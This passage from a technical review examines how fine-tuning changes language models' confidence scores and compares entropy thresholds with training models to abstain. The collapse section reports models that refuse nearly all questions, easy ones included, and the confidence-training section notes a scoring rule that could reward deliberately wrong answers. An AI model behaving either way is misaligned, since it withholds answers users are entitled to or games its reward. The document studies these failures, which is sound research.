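Flores, Spinoso di-Piano and Cheung (2026) found much less uniform results in *Confident in a Confidence Score*. They fine-tuned models on English–Afrikaans translation, SQuAD and GSM8K (grade-school maths problems), using 7,000 to 10,000 training examples per task. Training stopped when performance on 100 validation examples had not improved for two epochs. They repeated each run with three random seeds and computed twelve confidence scores.

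The next table shows how fine-tuning changed the relationship between mean token entropy and output quality in four of the models. The values appear to be Spearman correlations between confidence and output quality, which range from −1 to 1. A positive value means that lower entropy goes with better output. The latest version of the paper labels the values prediction rejection ratios (PRR), but the changes exactly match the Spearman correlations in an earlier version.

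| Model | SQuAD: before → one epoch → end | Translation: before → one epoch → end | GSM8K: one epoch → end |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART Base | 0.048 → 0.384 → 0.379 | 0.109 → 0.321 → 0.378 | −0.007 → 0.023 |
| Flan-T5 Base | 0.027 → −0.051 → −0.034 | −0.375 → −0.105 → −0.155 | 0.013 → 0.003 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.051 → −0.386 → −0.279 | 0.124 → −0.006 → 0.232 | 0.114 → 0.258 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.260 → −0.006 → 0.030 | −0.043 → −0.169 → 0.314 | 0.174 → 0.135 |

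BART's large improvement on SQuAD is measured against a model that had not yet learned to answer questions. BART is a small, older model whose pre-training only taught it to reconstruct corrupted text, so its confidence before fine-tuning could hardly have predicted the quality of its answers. Flores and colleagues make this point themselves and therefore also compare the end of training with the first epoch. BART's correlation on SQuAD did not improve between those two points.

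On GSM8K, the two smallest models stay near zero, probably because they solve so few problems that there is almost nothing to rank. The "before" values for GSM8K are the same constant for every score and look like placeholders, so the table omits them.

The degradation was strongest for Llama on SQuAD. After one epoch, answers with lower entropy tended to be worse, so a threshold on entropy would have withheld the better ones. But a different score based on the same model's probabilities became much more useful. It uses beam search to keep several of the most probable complete answers, then compares the probability of the top-ranked answer with that of a lower-ranked one. Its correlation with answer quality rose from 0.111 to 0.653 after one epoch and ended at 0.401. The model's distribution therefore still contained information about errors that average token entropy did not capture.

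#### How many scores got worse

The latest version of *Confident in a Confidence Score* adds Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 14B. It reports that 112 of its 216 combinations of model, task and score got worse after fine-tuning and 104 got better. This count seems to treat every fall in PRR as a decline. However, the paper does not reverse the sign of entropy, so high values still mean low confidence, and entropy's PRR falls when entropy becomes a better guide to correctness.

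With the sign corrected, mean token entropy improved between the first epoch and the end of training in 14 of 18 combinations of model and task. Three of the four declines were on SQuAD. For the two largest models, every change was smaller than the standard deviation between seeds, so those results could easily be noise.

In the earlier version, which used Spearman correlations and four models, 48 changes were declines and 96 were improvements. Only ten of these 144 changes were statistically significant, and eight of those were improvements. The abstract emphasises degradation, but the data better support the paper's more modest conclusion that one should not assume a confidence score still works after fine-tuning.

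The same sign problem affects a TruthfulQA case study that tested whether confidence could identify correct answers before and after fine-tuning. With low entropy treated as confidence, AUROC rose from about 0.55 to 0.67 for BART and from 0.51 to 0.63 for Flan-T5. It fell from 0.54 to 0.49 for Llama and rose from 0.43 to 0.48 for Gemma 2 2B. These two newer models were close to chance both before and after fine-tuning.

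Results also varied during training. The PRR of mean log-probability fell by as much as 0.200 in one epoch, for Gemma 2 2B on SQuAD. For Flan-T5 on the same task, the beam-search ratio was the best score for the first five epochs. From the sixth, the best was an entropy score averaged over several runs with random parts of the network switched off. Early stopping depended only on output quality, so it could end training just after a score had become much less useful.

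The amount of training data also mattered in some cases. When the researchers varied it from 100 to 2,000 examples, 13 of 144 combinations differed significantly. But more data also meant more training steps, and when they held the number of steps fixed, only five combinations still differed significantly.

### What changes the order of the answers

Flores and colleagues think confidence scores degrade because training changes them for reasons unrelated to output quality. They first compared each test output from one epoch to the next. The mean log-probability rose for 51% to 68% of outputs, depending on the model and task, often without an improvement in quality. However, this would hurt the ranking of answers by confidence only if confidence rose more for bad answers than for good ones.

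The researchers therefore looked at pairs of outputs in which the better output had higher confidence at first but lower confidence an epoch later. This can happen because the order of either confidence or quality flips. A flip in confidence accounted for 68.5% of such pairs on average across the first four models. The researchers then checked whether, in these cases, confidence had moved in the wrong direction for an output whose quality had stayed the same. For BART and Flan-T5, this was true of 74% to 98% of the pairs on SQuAD across the two scores tested, and of nearly all the pairs on GSM8K.

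These percentages are less informative than they look. They cover only pairs that started in the right order, but changes in confidence can also correct pairs that started in the wrong order. The ranking gets worse only if more pairs lose the right order than gain it. On GSM8K, outputs are either right or wrong, and the small models' outputs nearly always stay wrong, so their quality could hardly have changed. The explanation fits worst for Llama on SQuAD, where entropy deteriorated most and the figure for mean log-probability was only 1% to 16%.

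The researchers suggest that one possible cause is that models become more confident on questions that resemble their training data. They used the internal representations of BART and Flan-T5 to measure how similar each test question was to the nearest training example. The correlation between similarity and confidence was 0.10 to 0.21 for BART on SQuAD and 0.12 to 0.32 for BART on GSM8K, but slightly negative for Flan-T5 on GSM8K. Similar questions may also be easier, which would justify the higher confidence. The proposal remains a conjecture until someone compares equally difficult questions that differ only in their similarity to the training data.

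### Reinforcement learning with an adjustable entropy term

The experiment closest to a causal test varies how strongly training affects entropy while keeping the model, data and algorithm the same. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 maths problems using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In this form of accuracy training, the model generates several answers to each problem. Training then raises the probability of tokens in answers that score above the group's average (positive advantage) and lowers the probability of tokens in answers that score below it (negative advantage).

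The researchers added the term $\alpha H$ to the training objective, where $H$ is the average token entropy. This term rewards higher entropy when $\alpha$ is positive and penalizes it when $\alpha$ is negative. They compared $\alpha$ values of −0.001, 0, 0.001 and 0.002, and plotted the mean log-probability of right and wrong answers for each.

Before training, right answers generally had higher probabilities than wrong ones. After ordinary GRPO, both probabilities had risen and the gap between them had narrowed. These changes were largest at $\alpha = -0.001$ and smallest at $\alpha = 0.002$, and the loss of entropy followed the same order. Since only the coefficient $\alpha$ differed between these runs, this is good evidence that lowering entropy makes the model more confident in its wrong answers as well as its right ones.

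Part of that result is almost true by definition, since lower entropy generally comes with higher log-probabilities. The narrower gap is more interesting, and Jin and colleagues interpret it as a loss of the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. But dividing every log-probability by ten would shrink the gap tenfold and leave the AUROC unchanged. Showing that selective answering got worse would require the AUROC or a risk-coverage curve for each coefficient, and the paper provides only plots of the distributions.

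Training also raised the model's average accuracy across five maths benchmarks from 20% to about 45%, a far larger change than in the supervised experiments. The model may therefore appear more confident in its remaining errors simply because training corrected the ones it was less confident in.

#### Accuracy without the loss of entropy

The same study shows that a model can become more accurate without losing most of its entropy. One method adjusts the coefficient during training to keep entropy near its starting level. Other runs used only tokens with advantages of one sign. The table shows the average accuracy on the maths benchmarks and the entropy of the trained model.

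| Training method | Accuracy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, one update per batch | 44.1% | 0.118 |
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 45.0% | 0.018 |
| GRPO with entropy held near its starting level | 45.4% | 0.309 |
| No negative advantages | 42.3% | 0.015 |
| No positive advantages | 42.7% | 0.884 |

The last two rows fit the researchers' explanation of the mechanism. The model samples probable tokens most often, so reinforcing successful answers mostly makes those tokens more probable. Penalising failed answers tends to spread probability from those tokens to alternatives. The two runs had almost the same accuracy, but their entropy differed by a factor of about 60.

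Higher entropy is not necessarily more informative, however, because a model could spread probability over several wordings of each reasoning step whether or not its final answer is right. The experiments with $\alpha$ suggest that preserving entropy also preserves some of the gap between right and wrong answers, but how much this helps selective answering is unknown.

### Why the results conflict

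Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of score. Hu and colleagues found that mean token entropy got worse for LLaMA on TriviaQA, while sequence probability and semantic entropy improved on the same questions. Flores and colleagues found an even larger split between mean token entropy and the beam-search ratio for Llama on SQuAD. Two studies that each report a different score can therefore reach opposite conclusions, even if both measure correctly.

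The choice of metric can also reverse the result. Between the first epoch and the end of training, the Spearman correlation for Llama's token entropy on SQuAD improved, rising from −0.386 to −0.279. Over the same period, PRR fell by 0.116 after correcting the sign. The two versions of the paper may have used different training runs, so some of this difference could be chance. But the two measures need not agree, because Spearman correlation uses only the ranks of the quality scores, while PRR also depends on their size. Calibration and the gap between average log-probabilities are even less direct measures of selective answering.

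The number of epochs clearly matters, since the usefulness of an uncertainty estimate can change sharply from one epoch to the next. But after the first epoch, token entropy became more useful more often than it became less useful, so the evidence does not show that more training always does more damage. Hu and colleagues trained for only one epoch, and their gains might disappear if training continued until the model had memorised the answers. The 50-epoch experiments by Gekhman and colleagues make this plausible, but they did not measure confidence.

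Small updates are a less convincing explanation. Zhu and colleagues found that LoRA limited the damage to calibration, but in the experiments of Hu and colleagues, training all the parameters improved the ranking at least as much as adapters did.

Changes in accuracy probably contribute to the narrower gap after GRPO, when the share of problems solved more than doubled. They are less likely to explain the improvements on SQuAD, where accuracy rose by at most 1.6 percentage points. But even there, the model may have corrected some errors and made new ones, so only the AUROC on unchanged answers would isolate the effect of the scores.

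A close match between training and test questions might help, because the model learns the expected form of the answer without learning many new facts. This could explain why brief training on TriviaQA improved most scores on TriviaQA, while the released chat models that Huang and colleagues tested made many more confident errors on factual questions than their base models. It cannot explain the declines that Flores and colleagues found on SQuAD, because they also trained on SQuAD. Jin and colleagues found that entropy on the prompts themselves fell faster for maths problems like those in training than for other prompts, so a close match may cause more sharpening as well as more consistent answers.

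The models' starting point is perhaps the most appealing explanation, but the evidence for it is indirect. Hu and colleagues used models that had already been instruction-tuned, so their "before" measurements included any damage from that stage. A little training on the task could then have repaired some of it. Yet on SQuAD, token entropy became more useful in BART and less useful in Llama 3.1 8B, though neither seems to have been instruction-tuned beforehand. A direct test would give a base model and its instruction-tuned version the same short training on the task, then compare each with its own earlier results.

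## Entropy thresholds compared with models trained to abstain

If fine-tuning makes entropy worse at predicting errors, a developer can train the model to decline questions instead of relying on an entropy threshold. In the fullest comparison so far, this training lowered the error rate, but mainly because it improved the model's answers. Semantic entropy detected the untrained model's errors about as well as the trained model detected its own. However, further training for accuracy made semantic entropy less reliable on some datasets when the system answered only a small share of questions.

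### How training teaches a model to decline

*R-Tuning* (2023) uses supervised fine-tuning. The developer first asks the model every training question and checks its answers. In the version Zhang and colleagues tested, the model is then trained to give the correct answer followed by "I am sure" if it had got the question right, or "I am unsure" if it hadn't. An "unsure" reply counts as an abstention. Another variant replaces the answers to failed questions with refusals. It declined nearly all unanswerable questions, while ordinary fine-tuned models declined few.

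Labelling training questions by whether the model answers them correctly requires an answer key. Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues avoided this in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy* (2024) by using semantic entropy to choose which questions the model should learn to decline. They asked Llama 3 8B Instruct each training question once at a low temperature and ten times at a temperature of 1. If the semantic entropy of the ten samples was above a threshold, the training target was "I don't know the answer". Otherwise, it was the model's own low-temperature answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

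Training a model to abstain based on semantic entropy teaches it to keep making the errors it makes consistently, because semantic entropy misses them. If earlier fine-tuning has made the model's sampled answers agree too often, the training targets include more of these errors.

Tjandra and colleagues score a model by its distance from one that answers all $N$ questions correctly. If it gives $C$ right and $I$ wrong answers, the distance is

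$$AED = \sqrt{\frac{I^2 + (N-C)^2}{2N^2}}$$

For a model that answers everything, this measure equals the error rate. On sentence-length answers, the average was 0.364 after training on semantic entropy, 0.380 for the untrained model and 0.399 for R-Tuning. A variant of R-Tuning that computes entropy over exact wordings did much worse, at 0.521, probably because it treats paraphrases as disagreement. On short answers, training on the two kinds of entropy gave similar averages (0.428 and 0.438).

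The benefit depended on having a strong model judge which answers have the same meaning. Using Llama 3 70B as the judge gave the 0.364, while a smaller judge gave 0.411, worse than no training. Tjandra and colleagues didn't test a semantic-entropy threshold on the untrained model. The trained model doesn't need ten samples for each user question, but the researchers trained a new model for each of the nine thresholds they tried.

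Reinforcement learning doesn't need labels fixed in advance, because it scores whatever the model currently says. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, give +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. They train with GRPO, which computes the advantage of a response from its reward $r_i$ and the rewards of its whole group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

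Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. If four of five responses are wrong and the fifth abstains, the mean reward is −0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the abstention has an advantage of +2 and becomes more probable. Training on accuracy alone would give all five responses the same reward, so the group would provide no training signal. If three responses are right, one is wrong and one abstains, the mean reward is 0.4 and the abstention becomes less probable.

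Training discourages abstention only when a group has more right answers than wrong ones. This fits the expected reward, because a model with a probability $q$ of being right earns $2q - 1$ on average by answering, so it should answer when $q$ is above 50%. Wei and colleagues describe every group with an abstention and at least one right answer as discouraging abstention, which isn't quite right. In a group with one right answer, three wrong ones and one abstention, the mean reward is −0.4, and the abstention is above it.

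*UCPO* (2026) changes how advantages are computed. Without this change, an abstention gets a negative advantage when most of a group's responses are right, which the paper describes as an unintended penalty on honest doubt. UCPO therefore compares right and wrong answers only with each other, and bases the advantage of an abstention on that of the right answers. It discards groups that don't contain both right and wrong answers.

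### Scores that improve when a model answers less

Most papers on abstention training report a single score per model, which has to assign some value to each abstention. Zhang and colleagues point out that accuracy over all questions counts an abstention as an error, while the hallucination rate, the share of all questions answered wrongly, counts it as a success. Accuracy minus the hallucination rate, which Wei and colleagues call truthfulness, scores an abstention halfway between a correct answer and a wrong one. A model can improve any of these scores just by changing how often it answers.

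Wei and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5 7B on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts, show how large this effect can be. Without retrieved documents, the model got 7.9% right and 76.7% wrong before TruthRL training, for a truthfulness score of −68.8. After training, it got 3.6% right and 5.3% wrong, for a score of −1.7. Withholding the original model's answers at random until it answered equally few questions would have raised its score to about −7. Most of the improvement therefore required no ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Declining every question would have scored 0, better than the model did before or after training.

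The distance that Tjandra and colleagues use has the opposite bias. A model that always abstains scores 0.707, so a model that answers every question and gets 70% wrong would score slightly better. Accuracy among answered questions avoids assigning a value to abstentions, but it ignores how many there are.

### Better answers or better abstentions

To avoid these problems, Zhang and colleagues compared methods at matched coverage. They tested Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the reasoning model Qwen3 8B on Natural Questions (NQ), PopQA and TriviaQA. For each of the nine pairs of model and dataset, they trained one version with each of four methods: R-Tuning, TruthRL, UCPO and accuracy training. The four versions started from the same model and were trained on the same questions. All models reasoned before answering and answered from memory.

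A language model graded the test answers and agreed with human graders on 273 of 300. In 25 of the other 27 cases, it rejected an answer that people accepted, so the absolute risks may be a little too high. These rejections were about equally common before training, after accuracy training and after TruthRL, so they should hardly affect the comparisons.

At a fixed coverage $c$, a method can lower risk either by giving fewer wrong answers or by choosing better which answers to withhold. Zhang and colleagues separate the two:

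$$r(c) = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{ans} - \frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{dis}$$

Here $r_0$ is the starting model's error rate when it answers every question. Answering ability, $G_{ans}$, is the number of wrong answers that training corrected minus the number of right answers it made wrong, with the difference divided by the number of questions answered. Distinguishing ability, $G_{dis}$, is the rejection precision, which is the share of unanswered questions that the starting model would have got wrong.

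In the earlier example, four of the ten ranked answers are wrong. A threshold at 60% coverage withholds three errors and one right answer, so $G_{dis}$ is 0.75 and the risk is 0.4/0.6 − (0.4/0.6) × 0.75, or 17%. A model that declined the same four questions but had also learned to correct the remaining error would have a $G_{ans}$ of 1/6 and a risk of zero, although its abstentions would be no better than the threshold's.

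The following table compares TruthRL with thresholds on the starting model, averaged over the nine pairs. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether its answer is correct. The row for random withholding shows the starting model's average error rate, calculated from the paper's figures.

| Method | Rejection precision | Answering ability |
|---|---|---|
| Random withholding | 54.9% | 0 |
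| Mean log-probability | 59.5% | 0 |
| P(True) | 74.8% | 0 |
| Semantic entropy | 84.6% | 0 |
| TruthRL | 84.3% | 5.1% |

TruthRL seems to abstain far more accurately than a threshold on mean log-probability does, but that advantage disappears when it is compared with semantic entropy. TruthRL still had a lower average risk than semantic entropy at the same coverage (26.9% against 31.3%), and nearly all of that difference comes from better answers.

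Withholding answers by mean log-probability was only slightly better than withholding them at random, and on PopQA it was slightly worse for both Qwen models. This is probably because the score covers only the final answer, which the model writes after its reasoning. The reasoning has usually named the answer by then, so the model copies it with high probability whether or not it is right. The comparison includes no base models, so it doesn't show how much instruction tuning contributed.

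Wei and colleagues' figures also indicate that TruthRL improves the answers themselves. On CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions with retrieved documents, Llama 3.1 8B answered 92.3% of the questions before training, with a risk of 47%. After TruthRL, it answered 76.0%, with a risk of 26%. Withholding only wrong answers from the original model until it reached the same coverage would have reduced its risk only to 36%.

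### Training for accuracy and then applying a threshold

If the remaining advantage comes from better answers, ordinary accuracy training should provide it too. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained the models for accuracy alone and then applied a threshold to the results, a method they call Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select. For the threshold, they used both semantic entropy and a correctness probe, which they refitted after training. The table shows the average risk at the same coverage as each abstention-trained model, with arrows from the starting model's risk to the accuracy-trained model's.

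| Coverage matched to | Risk of that model | Semantic entropy | Correctness probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% → 22.8% | 24.8% → 20.9% |
| TruthRL, abstention reward 0.5 | 28.1% | 31.4% → 27.5% | 31.5% → 26.0% |
| TruthRL, abstention reward 0 | 26.9% | 31.3% → 27.4% | 31.5% → 26.0% |
| TruthRL, abstention reward −0.5 | 27.3% | 31.0% → 27.0% | 31.2% → 25.9% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% → 25.5% | 26.1% → 22.6% |

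R-Tuning and UCPO did worse on average than a semantic-entropy threshold on the original model. R-Tuning may do worse because its training targets include correct answers to questions the model had just answered incorrectly, which resembles the training on unknown facts that lowered accuracy in Gekhman and colleagues' experiments. UCPO's poor average is largely due to PopQA, where the two Qwen models answered 37% and 41% of the questions and got 61% and 72% of those wrong.

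TruthRL was much more competitive. The accuracy-trained model with a probe had a lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons, and its risk was 1.5 percentage points lower on average across all 27. This average advantage came entirely from Qwen3 8B, where it was 5.1 points. On the other two models, TruthRL was better by 0.3 points on average. The 27 comparisons are also not fully independent, because the three versions of TruthRL usually answered nearly the same share of questions. With semantic entropy instead of a probe, the overall difference was only 0.2 points.

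Accuracy training raised accuracy in all nine pairs, by 2.4 to 5.9 percentage points. Its effect on AUROC was mostly small for the Qwen models, but for Llama the AUROC of mean log-probability, P(True) and semantic entropy often fell substantially, especially on NQ and TriviaQA. The probe's AUROC remained comparatively stable, which suggests that the network still contained information about correctness that its outputs no longer reflected as well.

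The gain in accuracy usually outweighed the worse ranking. AURC improved in 28 of the 36 combinations of model, dataset and score, including many where AUROC fell. At matched coverage, accuracy training lowered risk in 81 of 90 comparisons.

#### The damage at low coverage

All nine exceptions involve semantic entropy. Seven are on NQ, and the other two are for Llama on TriviaQA. In each affected model-dataset pair, risk rose at the lower coverages but fell at the higher ones. The next table shows this for two models on NQ.

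| Model | Coverage | Semantic entropy | Correctness probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.7% | 19.8% → 36.9% | 28.2% → 23.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.5% | 34.5% → 40.6% | 38.7% → 31.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47.0% | 43.8% → 42.2% | 45.5% → 36.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.6% | 46.3% → 43.3% | 47.1% → 38.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.2% | 32.1% → 34.8% | 31.5% → 28.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.7% | 33.5% → 34.5% | 32.6% → 29.6% |
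| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.5% | 40.5% → 37.0% | 38.9% → 35.2% |

Accuracy training would help an operator who needs answers to half of the questions, with either score. But an operator who wants only the most reliable seventh of answers would get almost twice as many errors from Qwen2.5 if the system kept using semantic entropy after training. At that coverage, the clearly better score was semantic entropy before training and the probe afterward. The best score depends on the model's training and the coverage, and Phillips and colleagues have tested combinations of the two scores.

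Tied scores could explain the pattern, though the paper doesn't test this. If accuracy training makes all ten samples agree on many more questions, those questions all have a semantic entropy of zero. Zhang and colleagues choose at random among answers tied at the threshold, so risk should stay roughly constant until the system has answered all the tied questions. Consistent with this, Llama's risk on NQ after training is almost the same at 57% and 61% coverage. But a model that had become consistent in its errors without many exact ties could produce a similar curve. Counting the questions with zero entropy before and after training would help distinguish the two explanations.

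Each comparison includes only the questions on which every method in it produced a valid output, so the rows for one model cover different sets of questions and don't form a single risk-coverage curve. The starting model's risk still rises smoothly with coverage from row to row, which suggests that the differences between the sets are small. The increase from 19.8% to 36.9% is between two methods tested on the same questions, so those differences can't explain it.

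### A learned selector on a new dataset

Zhang and colleagues always fitted the probe on the same dataset they tested it on. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained a selector on TriviaQA and tested it on both TriviaQA and NQ-Open. An unmodified Qwen3 14B generated the answers. They trained the selector, a LoRA adapter, on 8,000 of the model's answers to judge whether each was correct. They compared the selector's score with the model's own P(True), and calibrated both scores on 500 separate TriviaQA questions.

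Each system's score measures how well it followed a requested confidence threshold $\tau$. A right answer scores $1-\tau$, a wrong answer scores $-\tau$, and an abstention scores 0. On average, answering scores higher than abstaining only if more than a fraction $\tau$ of the answers are right. The table shows the results at the two thresholds tested, with the selector's results averaged over three training runs.

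| Dataset and threshold | P(True): coverage, risk | Selector: coverage, risk |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 0.65 | 40.2%, 23.0% | about 41%, 16.2% |
| TriviaQA, 0.85 | 0.1%, 0% | 20.9%, 11.3% |
| NQ-Open, 0.65 | 21.2%, 63.2% | 14.7%, 45.7% |
| NQ-Open, 0.85 | 0.2%, 100% | 4.3%, 33.8% |

Coverage is nearly matched in the first row, and the selector's risk is about seven points lower. Extra labels alone don't explain the gain, because the results barely changed when Terven and colleagues used the same 8,000 labels only to recalibrate P(True).

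On NQ-Open, the selector still ranked answers much better than P(True), with an AUROC of 0.79 against 0.65. But a positive score required risk below 35% at one threshold and 15% at the other, and the selector's risk was well above both, so declining every question would have scored higher. The selector failed mainly because it was poorly calibrated. Its thresholds came from TriviaQA and were too loose for harder questions.

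Some of the shortfall comes from strict grading, which in the main results counted an answer as right only if it matched a reference answer exactly. In a review of 150 responses, 40 that had been marked wrong were right, 19 of them on NQ-Open. Correcting these grades raised the selector's average score on NQ-Open from −0.012 to −0.004, which is too close to zero to tell whether answering was better than always abstaining.

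Terven and colleagues also trained four versions of the answering model with reinforcement learning, using the same scoring rule in three of them. On TriviaQA, none scored higher on average than the calibrated P(True) filter. On NQ-Open, one did, but it still scored worse than always abstaining. The differences between training methods varied too much from run to run to be conclusive. Training used only 504 questions, compared with up to 10,000 in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, so this is a weak test of abstention training.

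### Why the answer rate is hard to control

In principle, a developer can set how cautious a TruthRL model becomes by changing $a$, the reward for abstaining. Answering earns more than abstaining on average when $q$, the chance of being right, is above $(1+a)/2$. Rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 should therefore produce models that answer when this chance is above 25%, 50% and 75%, respectively.

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the reward for abstaining had little effect on coverage, which differed by less than five points across these three rewards in eight of the nine pairs. In the ninth, Llama on PopQA, coverage rose from 38% at a reward of −0.5 to 46% at 0.5, although a higher reward for abstaining should lower it. Further tests on Qwen2.5 included a reward of −1, which penalizes an abstention as much as an error, and the model answered almost every question. Coverage dropped sharply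 at −0.9 and changed little as the reward increased further.

The way GRPO scales rewards probably explains much of this. In a group with four wrong answers and one abstention, the abstention has an advantage of +2 when its reward is 0. When its reward is −0.9, that reward is only 0.08 above the group mean, but the standard deviation is only 0.04, so the advantage is still +2. The size of the abstention reward matters only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, which may be rare when a model samples only five responses per question.

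However, the abstention reward did control coverage in Wei and colleagues' own experiment with Llama on CRAG. At rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, the model answered 84.6%, 76.0% and 66.3% of the questions, with risks of 32%, 26% and 24%. Retrieved documents may have made mixed groups more common, but neither study tested this. Even in this experiment, each reward setting required a separate training run.

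Asking for more caution in the prompt didn't work well either. Terven and colleagues trained one model with several thresholds, stating each in the prompt and using it in the reward. Raising the requested threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered the model's coverage on TriviaQA by only 2.0 points. Coverage dropped 2.2 points in a control model trained with a fixed reward, so tying the reward to the requested threshold didn't make the model measurably more responsive to it.

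#### Collapse into refusing everything

A model can also stop answering almost entirely. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how this can happen even with a KL penalty that is supposed to keep the model close to its starting point. Suppose the model answers with probability $p = \sigma(v)$, where $v$ is a logit that started at $v_0$. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one costs $\lambda$, and abstaining earns 0. The combined push on the logit is

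$$p(1-p)\,\bigl[(1+\lambda)q - \lambda - \beta(v - v_0)\bigr]$$

The first part of the bracket comes from the reward and the last from the KL penalty. Both are multiplied by $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. Once the model rarely answers, neither the reward nor the penalty does much to make it answer more often.

In a real network, questions share weights, so training on hard questions can also lower the answer rate on easy ones. If every question had its own logit, the logits for questions the model can answer would rise instead. Che and colleagues prove that the model collapses into abstaining under certain conditions, including that answering everything would earn a negative average reward and that the questions share a limited confidence signal. As the model stops answering, the average reward rises towards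 zero, so the training curve looks like steady improvement.

The researchers tested this on Qwen2.5 1.5B with a mixture of easy and hard questions. The model's first token meant either "answer" or "refuse". On 500 easy questions held out from training, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model still got 94% to 97% of them right. The probability stayed at 1.000 when the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions, which is strong evidence that those questions caused the drop.

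A 7B model also collapsed within ten steps but recovered after more than 6,000. This was a single run, so the timing may not be typical. The experiments used data designed to meet the main condition for collapse, and they restricted the decision to one token. A model that can reason first and then decline in its own words may behave differently.

The TruthRL models in Zhang and colleagues' study did not collapse in this sense, even where answering everything would have lost reward. Qwen2.5 would get about 80% of PopQA questions wrong if it answered them all, but its TruthRL versions still answered about a fifth of them. They answered about half of the questions on NQ and nearly three quarters on TriviaQA, so coverage was lower on harder datasets. The problem in those experiments was that developers couldn't adjust the coverage. Che and colleagues suggest that TruthRL avoids some of the trouble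 because it uses $\lambda = 1$. They show that when answers are rare, GRPO behaves as if $\lambda$ were 1 whatever its actual value, which makes no difference if $\lambda$ is already 1.

#### Training the confidence score instead

Che and colleagues propose training the model to answer every question and report its confidence, then using a threshold at deployment to decide when it abstains. The reward combines a proper scoring rule for the confidence with a larger reward for being right. The scoring rule alone could reward the model for deliberately getting hard questions wrong. If the model's chance of being right is $q$ and it reports that as its confidence, the rule's expected value is $1 - q(1-q)$, which is 0.79 when $q$ is 30% and 1 when $q$ is zero. With the combined reward, coverage at 1.5B parameters rose from 47% to about 80%, while accuracy and confidence scores also improved. The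 confidence came from a linear probe, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can learn to state it in words.

*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) also keeps the threshold, but trains the model to improve AURC directly, on the grounds that calibration is neither sufficient nor necessary for good selection. It reports large gains over competing methods. *SelectLLM* (2026) builds selective prediction into fine-tuning and reports better abstention at high accuracy on TriviaQA, CommonsenseQA and MedConceptsQA. These methods blur the distinction between abstention training and selective answering, since training can improve a model's score while a threshold still determines when it answers.

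### Where abstention training has an advantage

TruthRL matched the rejection precision of semantic entropy using a single response per question, without the ten additional samples and comparisons between them that semantic entropy needed. A probe takes almost as little compute to run, but it requires access to the network's activations and a set of graded answers. A model trained to abstain can also work behind an interface that returns only text. It lacks an adjustable threshold, but that may not matter much if a service needs only one level of caution.

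An operator can still make such a model more cautious. Zhang and colleagues fitted a probe to the answers of a Qwen3 8B model trained with TruthRL and used it to withhold more of them. On NQ and PopQA, this combination sometimes did better at low coverage than a probe on a model trained for accuracy, but it did worse near the highest coverage that both could reach. On TriviaQA, the two were about equal. Learning to abstain may therefore help in selecting the most reliable answers, even if it doesn't improve selection on average.

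TruthRL's caution also appears to carry over to other tasks. Wei and colleagues trained Llama only on CRAG and then gave it grade-school maths problems. It declined 2.7% of them, and the share it got wrong fell from 16.3% to 12.7%. A version trained with their form of R-Tuning, which labels a question "I don't know" if 256 attempts all fail, declined 91.3% of the problems, although Llama could solve most of them before this training.

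On CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, TruthRL abstained 84.5% of the time, while models trained only for accuracy were wrong on nearly all of them. The accuracy-trained models were at somewhat of a disadvantage because they had no threshold for abstaining. But a threshold would have to work on questions unlike those used to set it, and Terven and colleagues' selector did not do so on NQ-Open. Comparing TruthRL with an accuracy-trained model and a probe at the same coverage on an unfamiliar dataset would show which approach to abstaining transfers better.

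## Experiments that try to repair or replace the entropy signal

Experiments that try to repair the entropy signal also test what fine-tuning did to it, because each repair addresses a different change. If fine-tuning has only shifted a model's confidence scores, a new threshold is enough to restore selective answering. If it has made sampled answers agree too often, increasing their variety should help. If the network still contains information about its errors that no longer reaches the output, a correctness probe should catch errors that entropy misses.

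### New temperatures and new thresholds

Temperature scaling is a common way to recalibrate a trained model. A developer collects labelled answers, finds the temperature that minimizes log loss on them, and divides the model's logits by that temperature. This can bring confidence much closer to accuracy. But using the same temperature for every answer leaves their ranking largely as it was, so the error rate at a given coverage hardly changes.

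An operator who wants a particular error rate has to choose a new threshold. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (Lin and Dong, 2026) describes a way to do this with labelled questions and a target error rate $\alpha$. Each answer that would pass the threshold adds $1-\alpha$ to a total if it is wrong and subtracts $\alpha$ if it is right. The total is at most zero exactly when the error rate among these answers is at most $\alpha$. The method picks the loosest threshold for which this condition holds at that threshold and at every stricter candidate. It also adds a safety margin that shrinks as the number of labelled questions grows.

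The second requirement changes the result for the ten ranked answers used earlier (right, right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, right, wrong, wrong). Showing the first six answers would meet a 20% target, because one error in six is 17%. But showing the first four gives an error rate of 25%, so the method stops at three, even without the safety margin. This makes a chance run of right answers in the labelled set less likely to loosen the threshold.

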